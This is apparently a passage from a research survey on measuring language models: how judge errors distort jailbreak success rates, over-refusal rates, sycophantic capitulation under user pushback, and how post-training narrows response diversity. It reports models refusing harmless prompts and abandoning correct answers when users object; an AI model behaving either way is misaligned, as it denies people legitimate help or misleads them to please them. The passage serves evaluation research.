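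*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's two error rates from a sample of human-labeled responses and uses them to correct the judge's results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Applying one set of error rates to several models also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on all of them.

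That assumption is risky when comparing models of different sizes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail half the time and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both. The measured failure rates are still 46 and 60 per cent, because the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate are 0.76 and 0.16 on one model's responses, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the other's. In Pal's study, the judge agreed less with a human checker on small models. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B. Kappa does not show whether the judge counted too many successful attacks or too few.

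*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several safety judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models, and found that the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. Smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge. But people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that make up most of the responses to attacks. The result shows that judges do badly on difficult cases, but their accuracy over all responses would be higher.

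False positives accumulate when an attacker tries repeatedly, so a judge that wrongly flags 5 per cent of refusals will probably flag at least one of twenty. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack based on repeated attempts had the highest raw success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were really harmful. This correction removes false positives but does not add back successes that the judge missed.

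### Replies that neither refuse nor comply

Small models often respond to a jailbreak with something that is neither a refusal nor an answer. The bookseller's assistant, for example, might list unrelated titles and stop mid-sentence. Pal found such replies in 31.1 per cent of Qwen2.5-0.5B's responses to jailbreaks, 12.3 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's and 1.4 per cent of the 72-billion-parameter model's.

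How a study counts incoherent replies can change its conclusion. Suppose that out of 100 responses, 40 refuse, 30 comply and 30 are incoherent. The attack success rate is 30 per cent if incoherent replies count as failed attacks, 43 per cent if the researcher excludes them, and 60 per cent if anything other than a refusal counts as a success. A large model with only one or two incoherent replies would score almost the same under all three rules.

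*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) keeps ambiguous replies in the total but counts them as neither compliance nor refusal. It classifies a vague reply with no real content as a refusal, and a warning followed by the harmful content as compliance. Even with clear rules, categories can overlap. In Pal's study, the smallest model's success and incoherence rates add up to 101.9 per cent, so some incoherent replies must also have contained enough harmful material to count as successes. Incoherence is therefore not evidence of robustness, and a results table should report it in a separate column.

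### Over-refusal

Robustness figures need to include the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, as well as the attack success rate. For example, a bookseller's assistant that refuses every question would have an attack success rate of zero because it would never give away an ending, but it would be useless.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both in 21 open-weight models by their own count, though their full results list 22. They took prompts from four public benchmarks and generated one response to each with greedy decoding, over 7.1 million in all. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, labelled each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts that received an unsafe response. The prompts were mostly offensive or dangerous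 as written, with no jailbreak added, so this is a milder test than those behind most attack success rates.

On OR-Bench, a benchmark of mostly harmless prompts that look risky, models refused between 0.04 and 40.7 per cent of harmless prompts and complied with between zero and 29.7 per cent of toxic ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Llama-3-8B refused 11.1 per cent of harmless prompts and complied with 0.3 per cent of toxic ones, while Qwen2.5-7B kept both rates below 1 per cent. Airavata-7B did badly on both, refusing 40.7 per cent of harmless prompts and complying with 11.7 per cent of toxic ones.

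That near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata. Without it, the correlation on OR-Bench is about −0.38, which suggests models that refuse more harmless prompts tend to comply with somewhat fewer toxic ones. With so few models, this tendency could be due to chance, and it is too weak to infer one rate from the other.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's family matters more than its size. Most of their evidence compares successive generations of similar size, and their test for differences between families did not reach statistical significance. The models that do differ clearly in size show no single pattern on OR-Bench:

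| Models | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 32B, 72B | 0.80%, 0.17%, 0.32% | 0.16%, 0%, 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, 32B | 0.26%, 0.13% | 29.7%, 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | 3.67%, 0.26% | 0.46%, 4.36% |

The larger DeepSeek model complied with about half as many toxic prompts as the smaller one. The larger Llama model complied with more, but it also comes from a later release. Qwen2.5's reduction in harmful compliance amounts to one response out of the 655 toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

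The judges ranked the models very similarly for over-refusal (r = 0.99) but much less so for harmful compliance (r = 0.36). One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11 per cent and the other at 1.12 per cent. Small differences in harmful compliance between models may therefore come from the choice of judge.

Newer models also need both measurements. Most of the 52 models in *BioTIER* (2026) answered over 98 per cent of benign biology prompts. A model could reach that rate by being well calibrated or by never refusing. *RefusalBench* (2026) checks for the second possibility with 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Three of its 19 models, including Llama 3.3 70B, refused at most 1.3 per cent of the time.

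### Measuring resistance to pressure

When a user disputes a correct answer, the simplest measure is how often the model changes it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) defines two versions. If v₁ is the model's first verdict, v₂ its verdict after the challenge and y the truth, then over N trials

capitulation rate = trials where v₂ ≠ v₁ ÷ N

sycophantic capitulation rate = trials where v₁ = y and v₂ ≠ y ÷ N

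The first rate counts a model's correction of its own mistake as a capitulation. The second excludes corrections but still divides by all trials, which makes models that are rarely right look more robust than they are. Suppose a small model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and abandons 15 of those answers, while a large model answers 90 correctly and abandons 18. The small model's rate is 15 per cent and the large model's is 18 per cent, even though the small model abandons half of its correct answers and the large model a fifth.

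Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, avoid this by starting from answers that were correct. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia and switches to Sydney after pushback, that is a flip. If it stays with Canberra, that is a hold. If it withdraws its answer without committing to another, that is an abandonment, and they leave it out of the rate:

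flip rate = flips ÷ (flips + holds)

They separately count recoveries, where pushback turns a wrong answer into a correct one. They report that combining flips with abandonments can reverse a comparison, and that many apparent abandonments were only replies to how the user had phrased the objection.

Models also change their answers without any pressure. Huang and Cai wrote a verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, added either an objection or a neutral remark from the user, and asked for the verdict again. For one early checkpoint of OLMo-3 7B, the average probability of a flip after the neutral remark was 0.46. They therefore define capitulation as the excess:

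capitulation = flip rate after pushback − flip rate after a neutral follow-up

If that checkpoint flipped 60 per cent of the time after an objection, only 14 percentage points would count as capitulation. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses a slightly different control, which deletes the user's objection and keeps the rest of the conversation identical, so its measure also includes any effect of adding a remark.

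A model's measured resistance depends on how the user's objection is worded. Gupta and colleagues found that models adopted the user's answer 14.1 to 49.5 points more often when the objection named a specific alternative. They also warn against testing with greedy decoding. If a model gives in on 20 per cent of samples, its most likely response may still be to hold firm, and greedy decoding would then record no failures.

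*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced two measures of how well a model holds its position over a five-turn conversation. Turn of Flip is the turn at which the model first abandons its position, and Number of Flips is how many times it changes sides. *FIGS* (2026) objects that the user in these conversations never offers a valid reason to change, so a model that ignores all evidence would score perfectly. Over-refusal causes the same problem in jailbreak tests, where a model that refuses every request would also score perfectly.

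*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends the conversation to 25 turns and reports the share of conversations in which the model has collapsed by a given turn. It also reports the mean turn of collapse, counting conversations where the model never collapses as 25. Models that behave very differently can have the same mean. For example, the mean is 15 for a model that always collapses at turn 15, and also for one that collapses at turn 5 in half of its conversations and never in the rest.

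These figures also count some failures of ability as failures of resistance. Tang and colleagues count a conversation as a collapse at turn 1 if the model never stated the correct position. On questions with a false premise, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct collapsed within five turns in 57 per cent of conversations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51 per cent. But the Olmo model missed the false premise from the start in 37 of its 100 conversations, and Gemini in only 6. Among the conversations that began with the correct position, the Olmo model gave way less often than Gemini, in 32 per cent compared with 48 per cent.

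## How post-training narrows a model's responses

A base model can complete the sentence "A good detective novel for the train is" in hundreds of ways, because its training text contains that variety. After post-training, the same model may assign nearly all the probability to one or two titles. How much its responses narrow depends partly on the examples it learned to imitate and partly on how strongly training rewarded some responses over others.

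### Imitation copies the variety in the examples

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a set of example responses, or demonstrations. As *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows, this is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrations to the model:

KL(q ‖ π) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y) ÷ π(y))

Here q(y) is the share of demonstrations that give response y, and π(y) is the model's probability of giving it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows without limit as the model's probability of giving any response in the demonstrations approaches zero. Suppose half of the demonstrations recommend *The Hound of the Baskervilles* and half recommend *The Moonstone*. If the model splits its recommendations 40 to 60, the divergence is only 0.02. If it recommends *The Hound* 1 per cent of the time and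 *The Moonstone* otherwise, the divergence is 1.6.

Supervised fine-tuning penalises a model heavily for dropping answers that appear in the demonstrations, but gives it no credit for other answers. If every demonstration recommends *The Moonstone*, a model scores best in training by recommending it every time.

### Rewards turn small advantages into large ones

Under reward maximisation with no other constraint, a model earns the highest average reward by always giving the top-scoring response, even if another response scores only slightly lower. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the outcome's probability, so that an outcome earns less as it becomes more common.

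The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model's distribution and β sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximises this is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where R(y) is the reward for response y and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, the optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results. This follows from rewriting the objective as β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every model, and the divergence in the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

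Z cancels when one response's probability is divided by another's:

π*(a) ÷ π*(b) = (π_ref(a) ÷ π_ref(b)) × exp((R(a) − R(b)) ÷ β)

If response a scores one point more than response b and β is 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of a over b by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the two score the same, the odds don't change, whatever β is.

Even small differences in reward can remove most of the variety in a model's responses. Suppose the bookseller's assistant starts with three recommendations, and a reward model scores them 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8.

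| | Reward | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Moonstone* | 1.0 | 50% | 53% | 78% | 99.997% |
| *The Hound of the Baskervilles* | 0.9 | 30% | 29% | 17% | 0.003% |
| *Trent's Last Case* | 0.8 | 20% | 18% | 4% | almost 0 |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so β values from studies with different reward scales are not comparable.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that lost diversity is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the lower-reward one by more than 10⁴³. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty changes the formula for the optimum but does not by itself preserve variety.

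Rewarding all correct answers equally causes a different problem, because correct answers that were rare before training stay rare relative to the others. In mathematics and coding, developers often give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. The optimal model under these rewards gives no wrong answers, but the odds between correct ones are unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one run across a range of β values and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

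The formula explains why training did not make 2 more common, but not why some runs settled on 2. They probably did so because training uses a limited number of samples and can reinforce whichever answer happens to come up more often in them.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix that raises the reward of good but unlikely responses so that every good response has the same probability at the optimum, though real training can stop well before that point. In a test on open-ended chat prompts with Qwen3-1.7B, the starting model gave 4.01 functionally different responses per prompt. The count was 3.96 and 3.88 after training with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, and 4.14 and 4.62 with two versions of the fix. Standard errors were about 0.25, so the standard methods had no clear effect on this count. However, they lowered embedding diversity from 0.220 to about 0.19, and the fix did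 not restore it.

### How majority preferences become near-certainties

Reward models usually learn from people's choices between pairs of responses. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other. If 60 per cent of people prefer *The Moonstone* to *The Hound*, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the model's odds of recommending *The Moonstone* over *The Hound* by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. An assistant that initially recommended the two books equally often would then recommend *The Moonstone* 98 per cent of the time.

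*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect preference collapse, where training virtually ignores minority preferences. The paper replaces the KL penalty with a term based on the negative logarithm of the model's own probabilities. At the optimum, the model's probabilities then match the preferences in the reward model, which would be a 60 to 40 split in this example.

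Annotators may also favour familiar answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that annotators tend to prefer responses to which a base model already assigns high probability, even among responses matched for correctness. Suppose this preference adds α × ln π_ref(y) to the reward. The optimum then raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, it squares the probabilities, which for one-word answers is the same as halving the sampling temperature. This narrowing would occur even if annotators thought all the answers equally good in every other respect.

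Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but it has the same optimum, with the reward implied by the preference pairs. The argument therefore applies to both methods, though it does not show how much of the narrowing in any real model comes from preferences.

### Ten answers to each of 790 questions

Liu sampled ten responses to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. All ten responses fell into a single cluster on 40 per cent of questions when grouped by spelling and on 79 per cent when grouped by embeddings. On 322 questions, the responses formed several clusters by spelling but only one by embeddings. For example, the model said ten times in different words that watermelon seeds pass through the body harmlessly if eaten. Its answers about what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride differed in substance, with some giving the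 popular misquotation and others the historical version.

Both rates depend heavily on the similarity threshold. The spelling rate was 28 per cent at a threshold of 0.3 and 55 per cent at 0.5, and the embedding rate ranged from 60 per cent at 0.80 to 92 per cent at 0.90.

Raising the temperature helped only partly. In a smaller test, with five responses to each of 50 questions, the single-cluster rate fell from 62 per cent at a temperature of 0.3 to 38 per cent at 1.5. In another test, top-p sampling slightly increased the rate.

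To find out whether post-training was responsible, Liu compared two versions of Qwen3-14B on the first 200 questions, and then tested post-trained models from two other families:

| Model | Single-cluster rate | Average clusters in ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, post-trained | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 1.0% | 7.87 |

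The two Qwen models share an architecture and ran at the same numerical precision, so the difference between them is good evidence that post-training narrowed the responses. The comparison between families is only weak evidence about the effect of size, because each family has only one post-trained model, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model repeated itself more than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

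Mistral's low rate also depends on measuring similarity by spelling, since the embedding rates of 78 and 92 per cent given earlier came from the same model. A model can therefore look almost as varied as a base model by one method and almost completely uniform by another. Liu used spelling for all the comparisons between models, so there is no base-model figure to compare with the 79 per cent, some of which may arise because any two answers to the same question tend to have similar embeddings.

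### Which stage is responsible?

Liu attributes the narrowing of responses to preference optimisation. The evidence comes mainly from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from before and after each stage of post-training. A second test used Tülu 3, whose final model also went through reinforcement learning.

| | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
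|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr: single-cluster rate | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Zephyr: average clusters | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3: single-cluster rate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Tülu 3: average clusters | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Zephyr's single-cluster rates are weak evidence for singling out preference optimisation, because with 200 questions they correspond to zero, three and eight questions. The average number of clusters fell by almost the same amount at each stage, and in Tülu 3 it fell during supervised fine-tuning and then partly recovered. Token entropy, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, supports Liu's claim better. Zephyr's average fell from 1.175 to 1.055 nats during supervised fine-tuning, and then to 0.776 during preference optimisation.

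Parikh found instead that models' answers moved most towards those of other models during supervised fine-tuning, and that the range of each model's own answers also narrowed most at that stage. Parikh notes that part of this change is learning to answer at all, since base models often continue the text instead of answering.

Liu measured whether a model repeats itself on factual questions, while Parikh mainly measured whether it gives the same one-word answers as other models. Both findings could be right if a model first moves towards common answers and only later starts repeating them. But Karouzos and colleagues, who like Liu measured variety within a model, found that most of it disappeared during supervised fine-tuning. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including TruthfulQA, from checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The table shows the change in embedding diversity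 at each training stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Olmo 3 version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Whether a model is compared with itself or with other models therefore does not fully explain the difference between Liu's and Parikh's conclusions. Whether diversity is measured by spelling or by meaning may matter more. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, word diversity stayed stable or rose as embedding diversity fell, so a spelling measure could miss much of the narrowing during supervised fine-tuning.

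The training data also seem to affect which stage narrows the responses most. The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A model trained to imitate examples picks up their variety, so a large loss of diversity at this stage is unsurprising. The Instruct version started from the Think version's fine-tuned checkpoint and then trained on 2.2 million examples from more sources, which restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity. Preference optimisation then removed more diversity from Instruct, which had more left, than from Think. The two versions are not independent tests because they share a checkpoint, and the study did not vary the breadth of the data separately from other factors.

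Reinforcement learning changed the average diversity of the Think and Instruct versions only slightly, raising it in one and lowering it in the other. The reward formula might suggest a larger effect, because neither version had a KL penalty at this stage and perfect optimisation would therefore have left only the highest-scoring responses. The change was large on some tasks, however. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's.

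Some of these losses are improvements. A model that gives only the right answer is better, but less diverse, than a base model that gives five wrong answers and one right one. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers by also measuring diversity among correct responses alone. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit formatting instructions, 83 per cent of the loss also appeared among correct responses. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the figure was 38 per cent, so most of the loss came from removing errors. TruthfulQA was not among the six, so it is unclear how much of the uniformity on its questions comes from dropping false answers.

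Quality and variety can also conflict on tasks with no wrong answers. On story prompts, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 different stories in 16 attempts, while the final Think and Instruct versions produced about 2.6. Yet a language-model judge preferred their stories more than 97 per cent of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons.

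### Chat templates

The prompt format can also narrow responses. Chat services wrap each message in a template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, which included answering questions, completing stories and suggesting books. Each model received the tasks both with the full template and as plain instructions. The plain version produced more varied responses in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one story task, Qwen2.5-7B's average embedding distance rose from 0.18 with the template to 0.37 without it.

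In one example, Yun and colleagues asked a model for a random news item 1,024 times. The plain instruction produced headlines on sport, health, politics and other topics, but with the template most headlines were about science.

Yun and colleagues then removed the template in steps. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or with plain labels for the user and the assistant, recovered only some of the variety. The dialogue layout itself therefore seems to narrow the responses, probably because it appeared so often in training. The template also lowered token entropy early in the response. The gap between the two formats appeared at every Qwen3 size they tested, including the largest.

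Removing the template to recover variety may worsen performance on some tasks. In separate fine-tuning experiments, Yun and colleagues found that using the same format in training and use was important for mathematics and instruction-following. Some of the increase in embedding distance may also reflect differences in length and structure rather than in ideas, because responses to plain prompts varied more in both.

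*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that post-trained models are most certain about the next token in the assistant's turn, especially when continuing text they wrote themselves. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, median token entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat responses and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text without a template. Unlike base models, post-trained models also largely settled on a topic before writing the first word of a response to an open-ended prompt.

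Models of about 2 billion parameters showed almost no extra certainty about their own text, while models of about 70 billion showed 0.1 to 0.4 nats. The size groups mixed several families, so differences in training may explain part of that trend. In checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and only in the assistant's turn. Preference optimisation extended it to other formats, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. The stages can therefore affect different parts of a model's behaviour, even if one of them accounts for most of the lost diversity.

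Karouzos and colleagues changed a different part of the format by suppressing the Think version's written reasoning, so that it answered directly. Its accuracy fell sharply on harder tasks, but its answers became no more varied on most of them. They conclude that changes made when the model is used cannot undo the narrowing, but their test left the rest of the chat format in place. Yun and colleagues' results suggest that some of the variety remains available when the whole template is removed.

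### Models can also be too varied

Whether a model is too uniform depends on what its responses should look like. Skobelev and colleagues compare models with human responses using the collision probability, the chance that two responses to the same prompt match. For answers with probabilities p, it is Σ p². They then divide the model's figure by the human one:

collision ratio = model's collision probability ÷ target's collision probability

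A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means it varies more than people do, or is over-dispersed. If booksellers split evenly between two novels and the model splits nine to one, the ratio is 0.82 ÷ 0.50, or 1.64. With the splits reversed, it is 0.61.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. On three large social surveys, three of the four models had median collision ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, meaning their answers were more uniform than people's. On CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of programs rather than counting exact matches. The models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did.

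Further supervised fine-tuning on human responses corrected both errors. All four models ended with median ratios close to 1 on all three surveys, and on CodeNet they moved towards 1, some from above and some from below. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. For example, if fine-tuning reduces that divergence to 0.01, the collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1.

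With limited data, a model's responses can end up too similar or too varied. Random differences between training runs tend to make the average model's responses too similar. But a model may also keep some of its starting distribution, and if that distribution gives too much probability to answers that people rarely choose, the responses can remain too varied even after some fine-tuning.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned on data from the same sources they used for comparison, so their result does not show that general-purpose post-training will produce human levels of variety. A collision ratio of 1 also does not mean the answers are right. For example, an assistant that recommends *The Moonstone* nine times in ten has the same collision probability as booksellers who recommend *The Hound* nine times in ten.

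## Diversity and consistency across model sizes on ordinary prompts

Larger post-trained models usually give fewer different answers to an open-ended prompt than smaller models from the same family. They also tend to answer more consistently when someone rewords a question, although this trend is weaker and does not appear in some tests. None of the studies behind these findings involves an attack, so they provide a baseline for later results on jailbreaks and pushback. For example, if a large model recommends the same novel twenty times, twenty near-identical refusals from it may have little to do with safety training.

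### Different answers in ten attempts

Zhang and colleagues' NoveltyBench benchmark has 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers. The researchers wrote 100 prompts, which ask for random choices, loosely specified facts, creative writing or opinions, and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled ten responses to each prompt at temperature 1 and counted how many were functionally different. The table gives the results for the two families with published sizes, along with the benchmark's utility score out of 10, which also reflects quality.

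| Parameters | Model | Different answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Llama 3.2 | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| 3B | Llama 3.2 | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| 8B | Llama 3.1 | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| 70B | Llama 3.3 | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| 405B | Llama 3.1 | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| 2B | Gemma 2 | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| 9B | Gemma 2 | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| 27B | Gemma 2 | 3.03 | 3.77 |

In Gemma 2, the count falls with each increase in model size, mostly between 2 and 9 billion parameters. In Llama, it rises between the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models and between the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models, but the release also changes at both points. Within a release, the count falls with size, from 6.74 to 5.10 in release 3.2 and from 5.24 to 3.20 in release 3.1. The 70-billion-parameter model is the only one from release 3.3, so its low count may reflect different training as well as size.

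The pattern is less regular across product tiers. GPT-4o gave 2.88 different answers and the cheaper GPT-4o mini gave 2.65, which reverses the usual order. Cohere's smallest model, Command R7B, gave 3.58, while Command R gave 2.68 and the higher-tier Command R+ gave 2.79. In Google's Gemini 2.0 series, Flash-Lite and Flash were almost equal at 2.83 and 2.81, and Pro gave 2.25. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little because the classifier used to count different answers misjudges about a fifth of pairs.

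Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written. They gave eight different names for a dappled-grey filly that lives in the mountains and chose eight different cars as the best of 2023. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five responses that the paper prints. As a group, the eight researchers gave more varied answers than most of the models, even though they all worked or studied at one institution.

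Large models can produce alternatives when the prompt requires them. When Zhang and colleagues kept each earlier answer in the conversation and asked for a different one, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the human group. Rewording the prompt, or telling the model to be original, helped only slightly. The low counts therefore reflect what a model tends to say when asked in a new conversation, and they underestimate how many answers it can give.

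### Whether the extra answers are any good

The models rank differently on utility than on number of distinct answers. Llama 3.2 1B gave more distinct answers than any of the other nineteen models but has the lowest utility in the Llama family, while Llama 3.1 8B has the highest. In the Gemma 2 family, the smallest model ranks first on both measures.

Together, the two columns put bounds on the average quality of the new responses. Utility gives early responses more weight and gives repeats no credit. On average, 67.4 per cent of Llama 3.2 1B's responses were new, and new responses tend to come early, so they carried at least 67.4 per cent of the weight. Their average quality was therefore at most 2.81 ÷ 0.674, or about 4.2 out of 10. Llama 3.3 70B's 2.49 new responses carried at most 47 per cent of the weight, even if they all came first, so their average quality was at least 6. The same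 reasoning puts the average quality of Gemma 2 2B's new responses between 5.8 and 8.2. Many of the smallest Llama model's new responses were therefore poor, while the smallest Gemma model's were considerably better.

The reward model that rated quality, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, is built on Gemma 2 and may give higher scores to text in that family's style, which could bias the comparison between families.

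Zhang and colleagues also varied how likely a simulated user was to ask for another response. Larger Llama and Gemma models did better when the user read only one response. As the user asked for more, the larger models' utility fell faster than the smaller models' because more of their later responses were repeats. A smaller model may therefore be the better choice for a customer who wants ten recommendations rather than a single good one.

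### One-word answers from newer models

All the models in NoveltyBench's table date from 2024 or early 2025. The October 2026 version of Parikh's One-Word Census covers 105 models, some as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with eight one-word answers from each model to each of 96 prompts.

Agreement between the models is very high. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer makes up at least 80 per cent of the models' responses, and "oak" makes up 95 per cent of the answers for trees. For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with the first answers that American students gave in a study from about 2004. The most common answer made up an average of 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students', though the students were listing as many examples as they could and the models were giving only one.

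Models from the major laboratories give more uniform answers than small open, persona-tuned and search models. (Persona-tuned models are versions that outside developers have trained further, often to play characters.) The most common answer in each category made up an average of 64 per cent of answers among 87 major-laboratory models, compared with 56 per cent among 18 of the other models. When prompted simply to pick a word, the major-laboratory models answered "serendipity" 49 per cent of the time and the others 28 per cent.

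Parikh then removed 17 small or fast tiers, such as "mini" and "Flash" models, from the major-laboratory group, and the average rose from 64 to just 65 per cent. This shows that small tiers do not cause the agreement, but the comparison is a weak test of whether size affects it. Even if those 17 models had been only as concentrated as the 18 outsiders, removing them would have raised the average to just about 66 per cent.

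Comparisons within families are more informative about size. The next table shows Parikh's scores for several families whose model names include parameter counts, with the share of distinct answers converted to an average number out of eight. Surprisal is higher when a model's answers are less common among the other models.

| Family | Total parameters | Different answers in eight | Surprisal (bits) |
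|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 20B, 120B | 2.6, 1.7 | 1.88, 1.32 |
| Nemotron 3 | 30B, 120B, 550B | 2.8, 2.1, 1.7 | 2.09, 1.38, 1.25 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27B, 2.4T | 2.1, 1.6 | 1.57, 1.20 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B, 27B, 122B | 1.9, 1.7, 1.8 | 1.45, 1.28, 1.35 |
| Granite 4.2 | 8B, 30B | 2.1, 2.2 | 1.72, 1.69 |
| Hermes 3 | 70B, 405B | 1.8, 2.0 | 1.81, 1.95 |

In gpt-oss, Nemotron 3 and Qwen3.8, the larger models clearly repeat themselves more than the smaller ones. Size makes almost no difference in Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.2, and in Hermes 3, a persona-tuned family, the larger model is slightly more varied. GPT-4o gave a slightly higher number of different answers than GPT-4o mini (2.2 compared with 2.0), as it did in NoveltyBench. Diversity therefore still declines with size in some families as of 2026, but not in all.

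Differences in post-training can outweigh differences in size. The 405-billion-parameter Hermes 4 has a surprisal of 2.48 bits, while the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gives much more conventional answers, with a surprisal of 1.45 bits. The persona-tuned models average 2.50 bits, and the American frontier laboratories' models average 1.54.

Two DeepSeek models provide a cleaner comparison because they share the same pretrained base. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. V3.2, which had further training and a new reinforcement-learning recipe, did so in only 7. Later training must therefore account for most of the newer model's greater variety. When Parikh reran the test at temperature zero, the gap in surprisal shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55. The new recipe had mostly spread probability over more answers and had less effect on which answer was most likely.

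Some of the variation between commercial models comes from how companies serve them. Of the 105 services, 47 ignored the request for a temperature of zero. In the 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, average surprisal rose from 1.54 bits with the default setting to 2.10 bits without reasoning. A large model that reasons by default may therefore look more conventional than a small one partly because of its reasoning setting.

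The effects of size and release date also cannot be separated in this set of models. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while several of Anthropic's generation-5 Claude models became less conventional. Across the six main lineages, the trend was no longer statistically significant when Parikh compared only models of the same tier.

### Novelty compared with the training data

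Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, found that larger models in two families, OLMo and Pythia, usually write more novel text, meaning text that differs more from their training data. A model's responses can differ from the training data and still resemble one another, so this finding need not contradict the pattern.

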